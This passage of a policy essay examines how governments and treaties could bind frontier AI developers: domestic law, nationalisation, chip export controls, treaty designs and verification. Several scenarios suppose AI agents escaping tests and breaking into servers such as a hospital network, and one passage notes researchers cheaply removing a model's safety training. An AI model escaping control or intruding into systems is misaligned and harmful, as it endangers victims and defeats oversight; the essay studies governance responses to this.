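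These rules resemble the sample duty because both require a private company to report to its government and let outsiders in under an international agreement. A frontier developer has more in common with the owner of a licensed reactor than with the operator of a missile base. This comparison doesn't settle whether privately built AI is harder to govern than state weapons, because a developer needs no licence and AI differs from uranium in ways that affect what a state can do.

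### Whether a state can bind its AI companies

Every company is subject to its own state's courts and police, while a state with nuclear weapons has no higher authority over it. When the United States restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026, the company complied. It objected that the way around the models' safeguards that worried officials did not justify a broad recall, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. Parameter's *Anthropic CEO warns AI threatens global security like nuclear arms* reported that Anthropic was in court the same month challenging Trump administration restrictions on its products. A company that loses such a case has to obey the ruling, whereas Russia faced no comparable authority when it suspended New START.

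The small number of frontier developers also makes private AI easier to govern. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 summary of a longer paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected rules for the most capable models to affect only a handful of well-resourced companies, because training such a model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the number of companies near the frontier is probably not much larger. Most of these companies are in the United States or China, so two governments could bind nearly all of them. Developers also depend on large data centres that an official with a warrant can find.

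#### Copying

An inspector can notice when ten kilograms of plutonium are missing from a reactor, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. If a developer publishes the weights, no government can take them back as the Atomic Energy Commission could take back fuel. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a frontier model is much harder to train than to use, so many more people could misuse one than could create one. They expected increasingly sophisticated attempts at theft.

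Copying limits what any state can do mostly after a model is released or stolen, because the state then has to control everyone with a copy and enough computers to run it, instead of one company. The most useful duties are therefore those that apply earlier, such as securing the model's weights and testing it before release. Government ownership would not necessarily prevent theft. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a military programme under heavy guard, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union.

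#### Expertise

The people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that sell them, whereas the American scientists who best understood the bomb in 1946 had mostly worked on a government project. McNamara notes that AI experts are more closely aligned with commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. A regulator that depends on a company's engineers to explain a model may not know which questions to ask.

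This problem seems easier to fix than copying. Governments can hire people, pay outside evaluators and demand the same access as a company's own staff, as the European Commission now can. They will struggle to match company salaries, though, and an expert who leaves for a regulator may fall behind within a year or two.

#### Speech, property and trade secrets

Companies in the United States also have constitutional rights that an army doesn't have. Free speech, for example, has been an obstacle even to nuclear secrecy. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, which made the injunction pointless.

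AI developers could argue that the First Amendment protects model weights, so a ban on publishing them would be censorship. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The argument is weaker for weights, because programmers can read source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers as an expression of ideas. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

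Companies have also objected to reporting laws on the grounds that they compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the judges thought it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. The sample duty would probably survive such a challenge, since a report that an agent broke into a server is a statement of fact, but a court might block a law that made developers publish their opinions about the risk of human extinction.

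Trade secrets count as property, which the government cannot take without compensation. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, partly on this ground. But in the leading precedent, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that although a pesticide company's test data could be property, a company has no claim to compensation if it submits data to get permission to sell a product, knowing that officials may disclose it. A licensing law for AI could likewise require developers to submit data in return for permission to sell their products.

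Governments can also limit companies' secrecy without conflict. Anthropic's earlier proposal for a transparency law would let companies withhold trade secrets from published documents if they identified and justified each omission, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Chemical inspectors already accommodate a plant's secrets in a similar way. A regulator can often do its job with a confidential report.

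These rights can narrow a law or delay it by years, but they seem unlikely to defeat a duty to report incidents and admit evaluators. They are also an obstacle mainly in democracies. A Chinese developer that objected to a government order would have far less to rely on in court.

### Whether the state wants to

A government that can bind its AI companies may choose not to because so much money is involved. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of that is for frontier models, but the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which is less than $50 billion in today's money. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone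 underestimated it* (2026).

AI companies' spending makes sense only if customers keep paying for better models. A rule that delayed the next model by a year would hurt the companies' investors, lenders and suppliers, many of them voters or campaign donors. By contrast, a government that gave up missiles under an arms control agreement saved the cost of maintaining them, although their manufacturers lost business.

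AI companies also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Makers of missiles and warships have always lobbied too, but mostly by approaching the government as their main customer. AI companies have hundreds of millions of other customers, and can warn politicians that a strict law would take away something voters use every day.

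#### One model for civilians and soldiers

Governments depend on the same companies for defence. During the Cold War, the US military often led the development of new technology, and civilian companies adapted it later. McNamara writes that the military now relies far more on civilian innovation, and that the government finds the resulting advantages hard to resist. A defence ministry that expects to use a company's next AI model has a reason to oppose any law that would delay it.

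Regulators can separate most civilian uranium from military uranium by its level of enrichment. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. The separation isn't perfect, because the same centrifuges can keep enriching and reactors also produce plutonium. AI has no comparable separation between civilian and military models. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in an enemy's power grid, so a limit on the commercial product may also limit the weapon.

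This dependence doesn't always give the company more power than the government. In the dispute over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, the government was strong enough to impose duties on the company, but it wanted fewer restrictions.

Governments can lack the will to limit state weapons as well as private technology. They wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to build tens of thousands before they agreed to serious cuts. Private ownership adds a group of rich companies and investors who lose money if the government later decides to limit the technology.

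#### The rules that companies have asked for

Some of those companies say they want binding rules. In early June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. Eight days later, Anthropic released its own proposal and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that existing transparency laws were not enough.

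In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Qualified third parties would test each model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeat violations.

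Amodei's proposal goes well beyond the second half of the sample duty because it includes the power to stop a release. It is vaguer on the first half, since Amodei would have companies report serious incidents "promptly", whereas the sample duty gives them 72 hours.

In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had said the week before that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible.

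In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test models for national security threats before release, including foreign models and those with published weights. PYMNTS reported that he based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The law requires securities firms that deal with the public to join that authority, which can fine or expel them. Hassabis' body would need a similar law, because without one developers could choose not to join.

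One objection is that large companies ask for rules that suit them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found support for this in OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on the tests, thresholds or institutions that would assess models. If Congress adopted the override first, companies would be free of the state laws before the federal system could work.

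Rules can also keep out competitors, since a company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department and a smaller one may not. The proposal in Anthropic (2026) partly avoids this by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A new rival with little revenue could still reach the spending threshold, but it would no longer be a small business.

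Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to rule out. Anderljung and colleagues left the question open. Some of Anderljung's co-authors on their longer paper worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they called readers' suspicion of the paper "healthy". Gizmodo raised another worry, that companies about to go public may soon have to put shareholders before safety. It interpreted the companies as asking someone else to take control while they still could.

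The companies' motives are probably mixed, and matter less than they might seem to. Chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to protect their exports, and the inspections were still real. A better test is whether a company supports a specific bill that would burden it. Anthropic backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, although they require little that it wasn't already doing. OpenAI opposed California's stricter bill in 2024. If Congress ever debates a power to block releases, the companies' positions will make it clearer which of them meant what they proposed.

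For now, the industry's calls for regulation make a law somewhat easier to pass, because legislators can cite them when opponents claim the law would destroy the industry. The calls don't change the position of a government that opposes new rules for its own reasons.

### Whether other states can check

Even if the United States passed the law that Amodei wants, China would still have to decide whether to believe that American officials were enforcing it.

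The United States and Russia could agree on a limit for nuclear weapons and count them. Even after inspections stopped, American intelligence could estimate that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit through much of 2024 and might briefly have exceeded it by a few. New START could also keep the same limit for 15 years, because a warhead in 2026 does about as much damage as one did in 2011.

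No such number exists for AI. Even a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each year. Amodei recalls that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. McNamara notes that the NPT came about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty took even five years to negotiate, the systems in use when talks began would no longer be in use when they ended. A technical body could update the thresholds, but each government would then have to trust that body as well.

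Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials could in principle track the chips inside them. This would show foreign governments where a company might be training a model, but not what the model can do or whether anyone has tested it.

Private ownership makes some kinds of oversight easier. A company sells its model abroad, so foreign experts can test the public version. It has to answer to regulators wherever it does business, and the European Commission can demand its records and fine it. Its employees change jobs, and some talk to journalists. Once it lists its shares, it also has to describe its main risks to investors. None of this applies to a military laboratory, and no foreign regulator could demand information from the US Air Force under threat of a fine.

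Nuclear rules also open the private part of the industry, rather than the state's part, to foreign inspectors. IAEA inspectors can enter eligible commercial reactors in the United States, but the government excludes every site with direct national security significance.

The national security exclusion in the nuclear rules was workable for the United States because its power stations and weapons plants were largely in separate places. The same AI model may be used to write a bank's software and to plan military operations, so a government could claim the exclusion for the whole laboratory. Negotiators would have to settle in advance how inspectors could test a model without learning how the armed forces use it. Otherwise, an AI treaty that copied the nuclear exclusion might exempt the companies it was meant to cover.

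### Whether nationalisation would help

If private ownership makes AI harder to govern, a government could take over the developers, much as Congress took ownership of fissionable material in 1946. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. He thinks they may then need more aggressive regulation, but he doesn't propose nationalisation.

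Public ownership would end the commercial race inside one country. Officials could order a training run to stop, and no investor would lose money. A government that promised another to delay a model could carry out the promise itself, as it can with missiles.

The takeover would be much harder than in 1946, when hardly anyone had private nuclear assets to lose. A US president would need authority from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without it. Even with that authority, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which for the leading developers would surely run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would get the computers and the weights, but it could not force the researchers to stay or recall weights that others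 had already copied or published.

Foreign governments might be worse off if the US government built advanced AI itself. Most of the laws that now bind developers would not apply to a model the government built for defence. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the Framework Convention also excludes defence, and California could not fine the Pentagon. There might be no public version for foreigners to test and no offices abroad for their regulators to act against. China would face an American state weapons programme and would probably bring its own developers under state control too. The two countries would then have the same problem they have with other state arsenals, except that they could not count the weapons.

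Amodei warns that powerful AI could also let a government entrench itself at home, for example with drones that would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He runs a private company and has an interest in keeping it private, but the point doesn't depend on his motives. A regulator and a company can take each other to court, and much of that check would disappear if the government both built the models and decided whether they were safe.

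Nationalisation would therefore help a willing government carry out its promises, but would do little to make an unwilling one comply. It would also make the promises harder for others to check. It might still be justified if private companies could not protect the most dangerous models from theft, since a government can guard a site with soldiers, or if a single mistake could be catastrophic. But it would be an odd choice for a government that mainly wanted an international agreement.

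The 1954 act offers a less drastic model. Congress could leave developers privately owned, require a licence to train models above a certain level, and let the government suspend licences in an emergency. It could also copy section 122 and instruct the regulator to give maximum effect to any later agreement on AI that Congress approves. If governments then agreed on the sample duty, the regulator could add the 72-hour deadline and evaluator access to every licence without a new statute.

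## Making duties hold across borders

A regulator can put the sample duty into every licence it issues, but frontier AI work often spans several countries. A developer can have its head office in California, rent chips in Malaysia and sell to customers in Germany. If one of those countries has not joined the treaty, the others have to work out which parts of the business they can regulate.

### Jurisdiction at home and abroad

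A state can generally make rules for what happens on its territory and for its own citizens and companies anywhere. Many states also claim authority over foreign conduct that does substantial harm at home. The United States could therefore require an American developer to report an incident at a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia could require a report too, because the data centre is on its territory. A developer can usually file both reports, unless the host country forbids it to send its logs abroad.

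Enforcing a rule abroad is much harder than making one. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the world court of the time held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. So American inspectors could not enter the Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's permission, but an American court could order the developer to hand over records it controls there.

A government has even less power over a company with no staff or property in the country. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total for collecting people's photographs from the internet. The company appears to have paid none of these fines.

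### Conditions for selling in a market

A government can instead make access to its market depend on following its rules. The EU does this through the AI Act, which generally requires a developer based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact.

A government can make a foreign company follow its rules if the company wants customers there badly enough. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored access within about a month. In 2024 Meta instead kept its new multimodal models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

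The Chinese developer DeepSeek told the same Italian authority in January 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores that week. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, and Italians could still download them.

A condition on sales also does little to control a model that is not for sale. Many of the intrusions in 2026 happened during internal tests, and a developer could run such tests in a country outside the treaty.

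### Export controls on chips and rented computing

Governments can act before an AI model exists by controlling who receives advanced chips. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the office receiving them is elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). In January 2026, BIS also made some licences conditional on checks against unauthorised remote use and required the applicants to list remote users from eight places, including China and Russia.

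Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China, but renting appeared to be legal.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. That equals about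 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s and serves only local banks. In 2027 its operator agrees to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. This change of use counts as a transfer even though the chips stay where they are, so the operator needs a licence. Splitting the rental into 500 chips at each of two sites that work as one would not avoid the requirement, because BIS adds up "linked data centers". Renting out only 500 chips in total would keep the operator below the limit.

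A company selling more chips to the data centre must also ask how the operator checks its customers. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The only notable exception, for systems that recommend products or content, requires a filing with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

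The limit is low for training. If each of the 750 chips averaged 400 trillion operations a second, a company would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than a decade to reach California's 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers many customers that are far from being able to train frontier models.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

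The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department could respond to a country that tolerates evasion by imposing import restrictions or adding companies to its Entity List of foreign parties that need special licences. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure may have prompted that announcement, but the rule itself came later.

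There is some evidence that losing rented chips would hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. But the rule would not make Moonshot any safer, because a Chinese developer that admits outside evaluators gets no more chips under the rule than one that refuses.

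A government that wanted to promote the sample duty could write it into chip licences. The licences would require each data centre to make its large customers report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit evaluators, and to stop serving any that refused. This could bind a foreign developer by contract even if its own government had not joined any agreement. The US government would have to support this approach, though, and so far it has used chip controls to hold back rivals.

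### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still license developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

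The proposal borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits governments, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately judges whether other countries' regulators meet those standards. In 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until the FAA restored it in 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. The restriction gave the airlines a strong reason to want their own government to regulate them better.

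Under the AI version, national licences would cover developers, models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres could not serve an unlicensed developer, so a company that lost its licence would also lose access to the computers it rented. The organisation could inspect developers on request for governments too small to do it themselves.

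Under an optional part of the design, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get its certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually depends on other governments' will to act, but these restrictions would apply unless governments made an effort to exempt it. Trager and colleagues concede that such an arrangement could unravel if a large market left.

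A ban on imports made with uncertified AI models would be hard to enforce. An airport can easily tell which country's plane has landed, but a customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to write a car's software. So many companies now write software with AI that a strict ban could also cover almost any import. Restricting only access to the uncertified models themselves would be more practical. Agreeing on standards would also be harder than in aviation or nuclear power, where the major powers had more interests in common.

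### Three designs for a treaty

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a system centred on chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he starts with national rules for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At first, developers would notify their government of a planned run, and they might later need its approval. Auditors would check how data centres were used, and regulators could eventually decide whether a company may release a high-risk model.

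An International AI Agency, which would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, would then certify these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Duties would still reach developers through national law, but a company or country that ignored them could lose its supply of chips. Cutting off supply is plausible because so few companies make the chips. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while each of the dual-use goods controlled for nuclear purposes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed huge amounts of computing power.

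A conditional safety treaty would let AI development continue as long as it passed inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of proposals, recommends strict oversight of development above a computing threshold, with audits of models, security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

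Such an order would bind companies only if each party had already passed a law requiring its regulator to carry it out. Without that law, a government would decide for itself whether to stop its best company after a failed audit, when it would be least willing to do so.

Other proposals would ban training above a fixed limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight plans for international agreements, covers four of them, with very different limits. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest, 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 20 times that many. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, and require licences below it.

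| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Oversight | What would stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National rules from 10²⁶ | National regulators, which an international agency certifies | Loss of chips |
| Conditional safety treaty | Strict oversight above a threshold | Network of AI safety institutes | An order to pause |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Ban above 10²⁵ | Inspectors and a chip registry | Chips that stop without a renewed licence, and limits on chip production |
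| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring from 10²² | Coalition led by the United States and China | Inspectors at every chip site, who could have the power cut |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10²⁷, licences from 10²⁵ | Licensing system | Inspections and chip kill switches |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10²⁷, licences from 10²⁵ | Licensing system | Approval before training, and chip kill switches |

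Under the Scher proposal, owners would have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Each party would need a law requiring this, but inspectors could then watch the chips directly instead of relying on the developer's honesty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Checking that parties comply

Verification would usually begin with each government declaring its large data centres, chips and training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the work into two checks by the other parties: that the declared chips were used as the government said, and that it has no undeclared ones.

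*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods it examined need years of development. Baker and colleagues also found that whistleblower programmes were ready to use, but that devices in or around the chips would be open to cheating until engineers made substantial progress. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) looked for methods that could work within about a year. The table combines these findings with the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

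| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Ready | Costly, intrusive and possible to stage |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Ready | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Cloud billing and electricity records | Ready for rough checks | Cannot reliably identify AI training if someone disguises it |
| Timing a chip's replies to work out where it is | About a year | Someone who steals the chip's secret key can fake its location |
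| Registry of chips | Near term | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Sensors and network taps beside the chips | Needs development | Nobody has tested them against determined cheats |
| Counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread | Requires new chips |
| Cryptographic proof of what a company trained | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |

Even an inspection can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators shipped the real servers away and filled a site with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company being inspected name its representatives in advance, and that inspectors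 check their credentials on arrival and test whether the equipment runs.

Hidden data centres are a bigger problem, and how big depends on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot sites that draw over 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these sites have large cooling systems. A site with 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital or hotel from above, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

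If training above 10²⁴ operations were banned, 1,000 chips each running 400 trillion operations a second would reach the limit in about a month, and the container would reach it in under ten months. A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to police, since even 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it. A lower limit would prevent more of the dangerous training, but governments would be less able to tell whether anyone was breaking it.

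Tracking new chips is more promising than searching for old ones, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips. Public sources can link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is still more than enough for a hidden data centre.

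Counting chips would also do little to help check compliance with the first half of the sample duty. It could show that a developer ran a large computing job, but not that one of the developer's agents broke into a hospital's network. Other governments would have to learn of the break-in from the hospital, the developer's logs or an employee.

### When a government helps its company to hide a breach

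A regulator that suspects a company in its own country can get a warrant, question staff under oath and prosecute anyone who lies. Foreign governments can do none of this, and the state they are checking may be forging the records itself.

A method that catches a smuggler may fail against a state. Timing a chip's replies is a good way to detect that a reseller has moved it to another country, but a state has the laboratories to try to extract the chip's secret key and, if it succeeded, could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Employees who report a breach to a domestic regulator may have legal protection, but those who tell a foreign government could go to prison for spying. Satellites can still photograph a country without its permission, while aircraft need access to its airspace.

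Perfect security may not be necessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for devices that reveal tampering, the standard used in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof ones. A broken seal gives other states a reason to demand an explanation, even though it doesn't prove cheating. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

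The surveys have not settled how rival states would check each other's regulators. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods mainly for BIS. They think these methods could later support a treaty, but China would then see BIS as a rival's agency.

The sample duty does not require governments to pass on the reports they receive. Suppose a developer's agents break into a foreign ministry, and the developer reports it to its own government within 72 hours. If that government keeps quiet because it wants to use the same way in, neither it nor the developer has broken the duty. Negotiators should require governments to pass reports on, at least when the victim is in another party's territory.

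### Moving to a laxer country

A developer could try to avoid the rules by moving to another jurisdiction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only the EU and South Korea, among the twenty it covered, combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. In most of the others, a company could train a very large model without crossing any legal threshold.

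The best evidence of relocation is that Chinese companies have moved computing to Southeast Asia. This shows that developers will cross borders to get around a rule that is burdensome enough. But those companies wanted chips they could not buy at home, and they did not move their headquarters. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, did move its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, apparently to reach foreign investors and customers. No leading developer seems to have moved its headquarters to escape a safety law.

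A duty to report incidents and admit evaluators is probably too small a burden to make an AI developer move abroad. A developer that moved would have to persuade its researchers to follow, find enough chips and electricity, and still obey the rules wherever it sold its models. Relocation would be more likely under a ban on training, because a company that could not build its next model at home would have much more to gain by leaving.

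Governments can also write rules that companies can't escape by moving. Under the US chip rules, a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same restrictions as its parent. A safety law could similarly apply to a parent company and any data centre it uses abroad.

### Openly released models

Published weights are a more serious problem, because nobody can recall them. The developer also doesn't know who is running the model, so it can't report incidents that happen on other people's computers.

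Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights were about three months behind the best models overall. If the gap is still about the same, a dangerous ability that regulators find in a closed model in January could appear in a downloadable model around April.

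Open release makes the second half of the sample duty easier to meet in one way, because any evaluator can test a published model without asking the developer. But testing after release comes too late to prevent the release.

Few US laws stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. The November chip rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. BIS had never enforced that control, and it had never covered published weights.

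### The sample duty when a developer's country stays out

Suppose the EU, Norway and Japan have joined a treaty containing the sample duty, but the United States has not. A developer in San Francisco sells a model in Germany, rents a data centre in Norway and trains its next model in Texas.

The EU can require the developer to report incidents involving the model it sells there and to admit evaluators as a condition of staying on the market. Norway can put the same duties on anyone who uses a large data centre on its territory. If agents escaped from the Norwegian site, inspectors could enter the building and the regulator could order the operator to cut the power.

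Suppose agents escape from a test of the new model in Texas and break into a hospital's computers in Osaka. Japan can open a criminal investigation and ask American prosecutors for help. California or New York may require the developer to report the incident to state officials, but the United States has no treaty duty to warn Japan. The developer may have no duty to tell Japan either, if it doesn't sell the model there.

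The parties could close most of this gap with a broader condition on sales. To sell any model in their markets, a developer would have to report serious incidents involving any of its models, wherever they happened, and give evaluators access to its unreleased models. A company with billions of dollars in sales to Europe and Japan would find that hard to refuse. The US government would probably object that foreigners were regulating a laboratory in Texas, and it could retaliate with tariffs, so the parties would need to stay united.

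The parties could put little pressure on American developers by restricting chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which would give the parties some leverage in theory. But a ban on selling those machines would take years to affect a developer that already had its chips, and it would also hurt the parties' own companies.

Chip export controls would be a much stronger tool if the developer were in a small country that relied on American chips. The United States could make the sample duty a condition of the export licence, whether or not it had joined the treaty. If the developer had already bought its chips, sold nothing abroad and published its weights for free, the parties could still restrict its future chip supplies and prosecute people at home who misused the model. But they could not make the developer report anything or let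 inspectors in.
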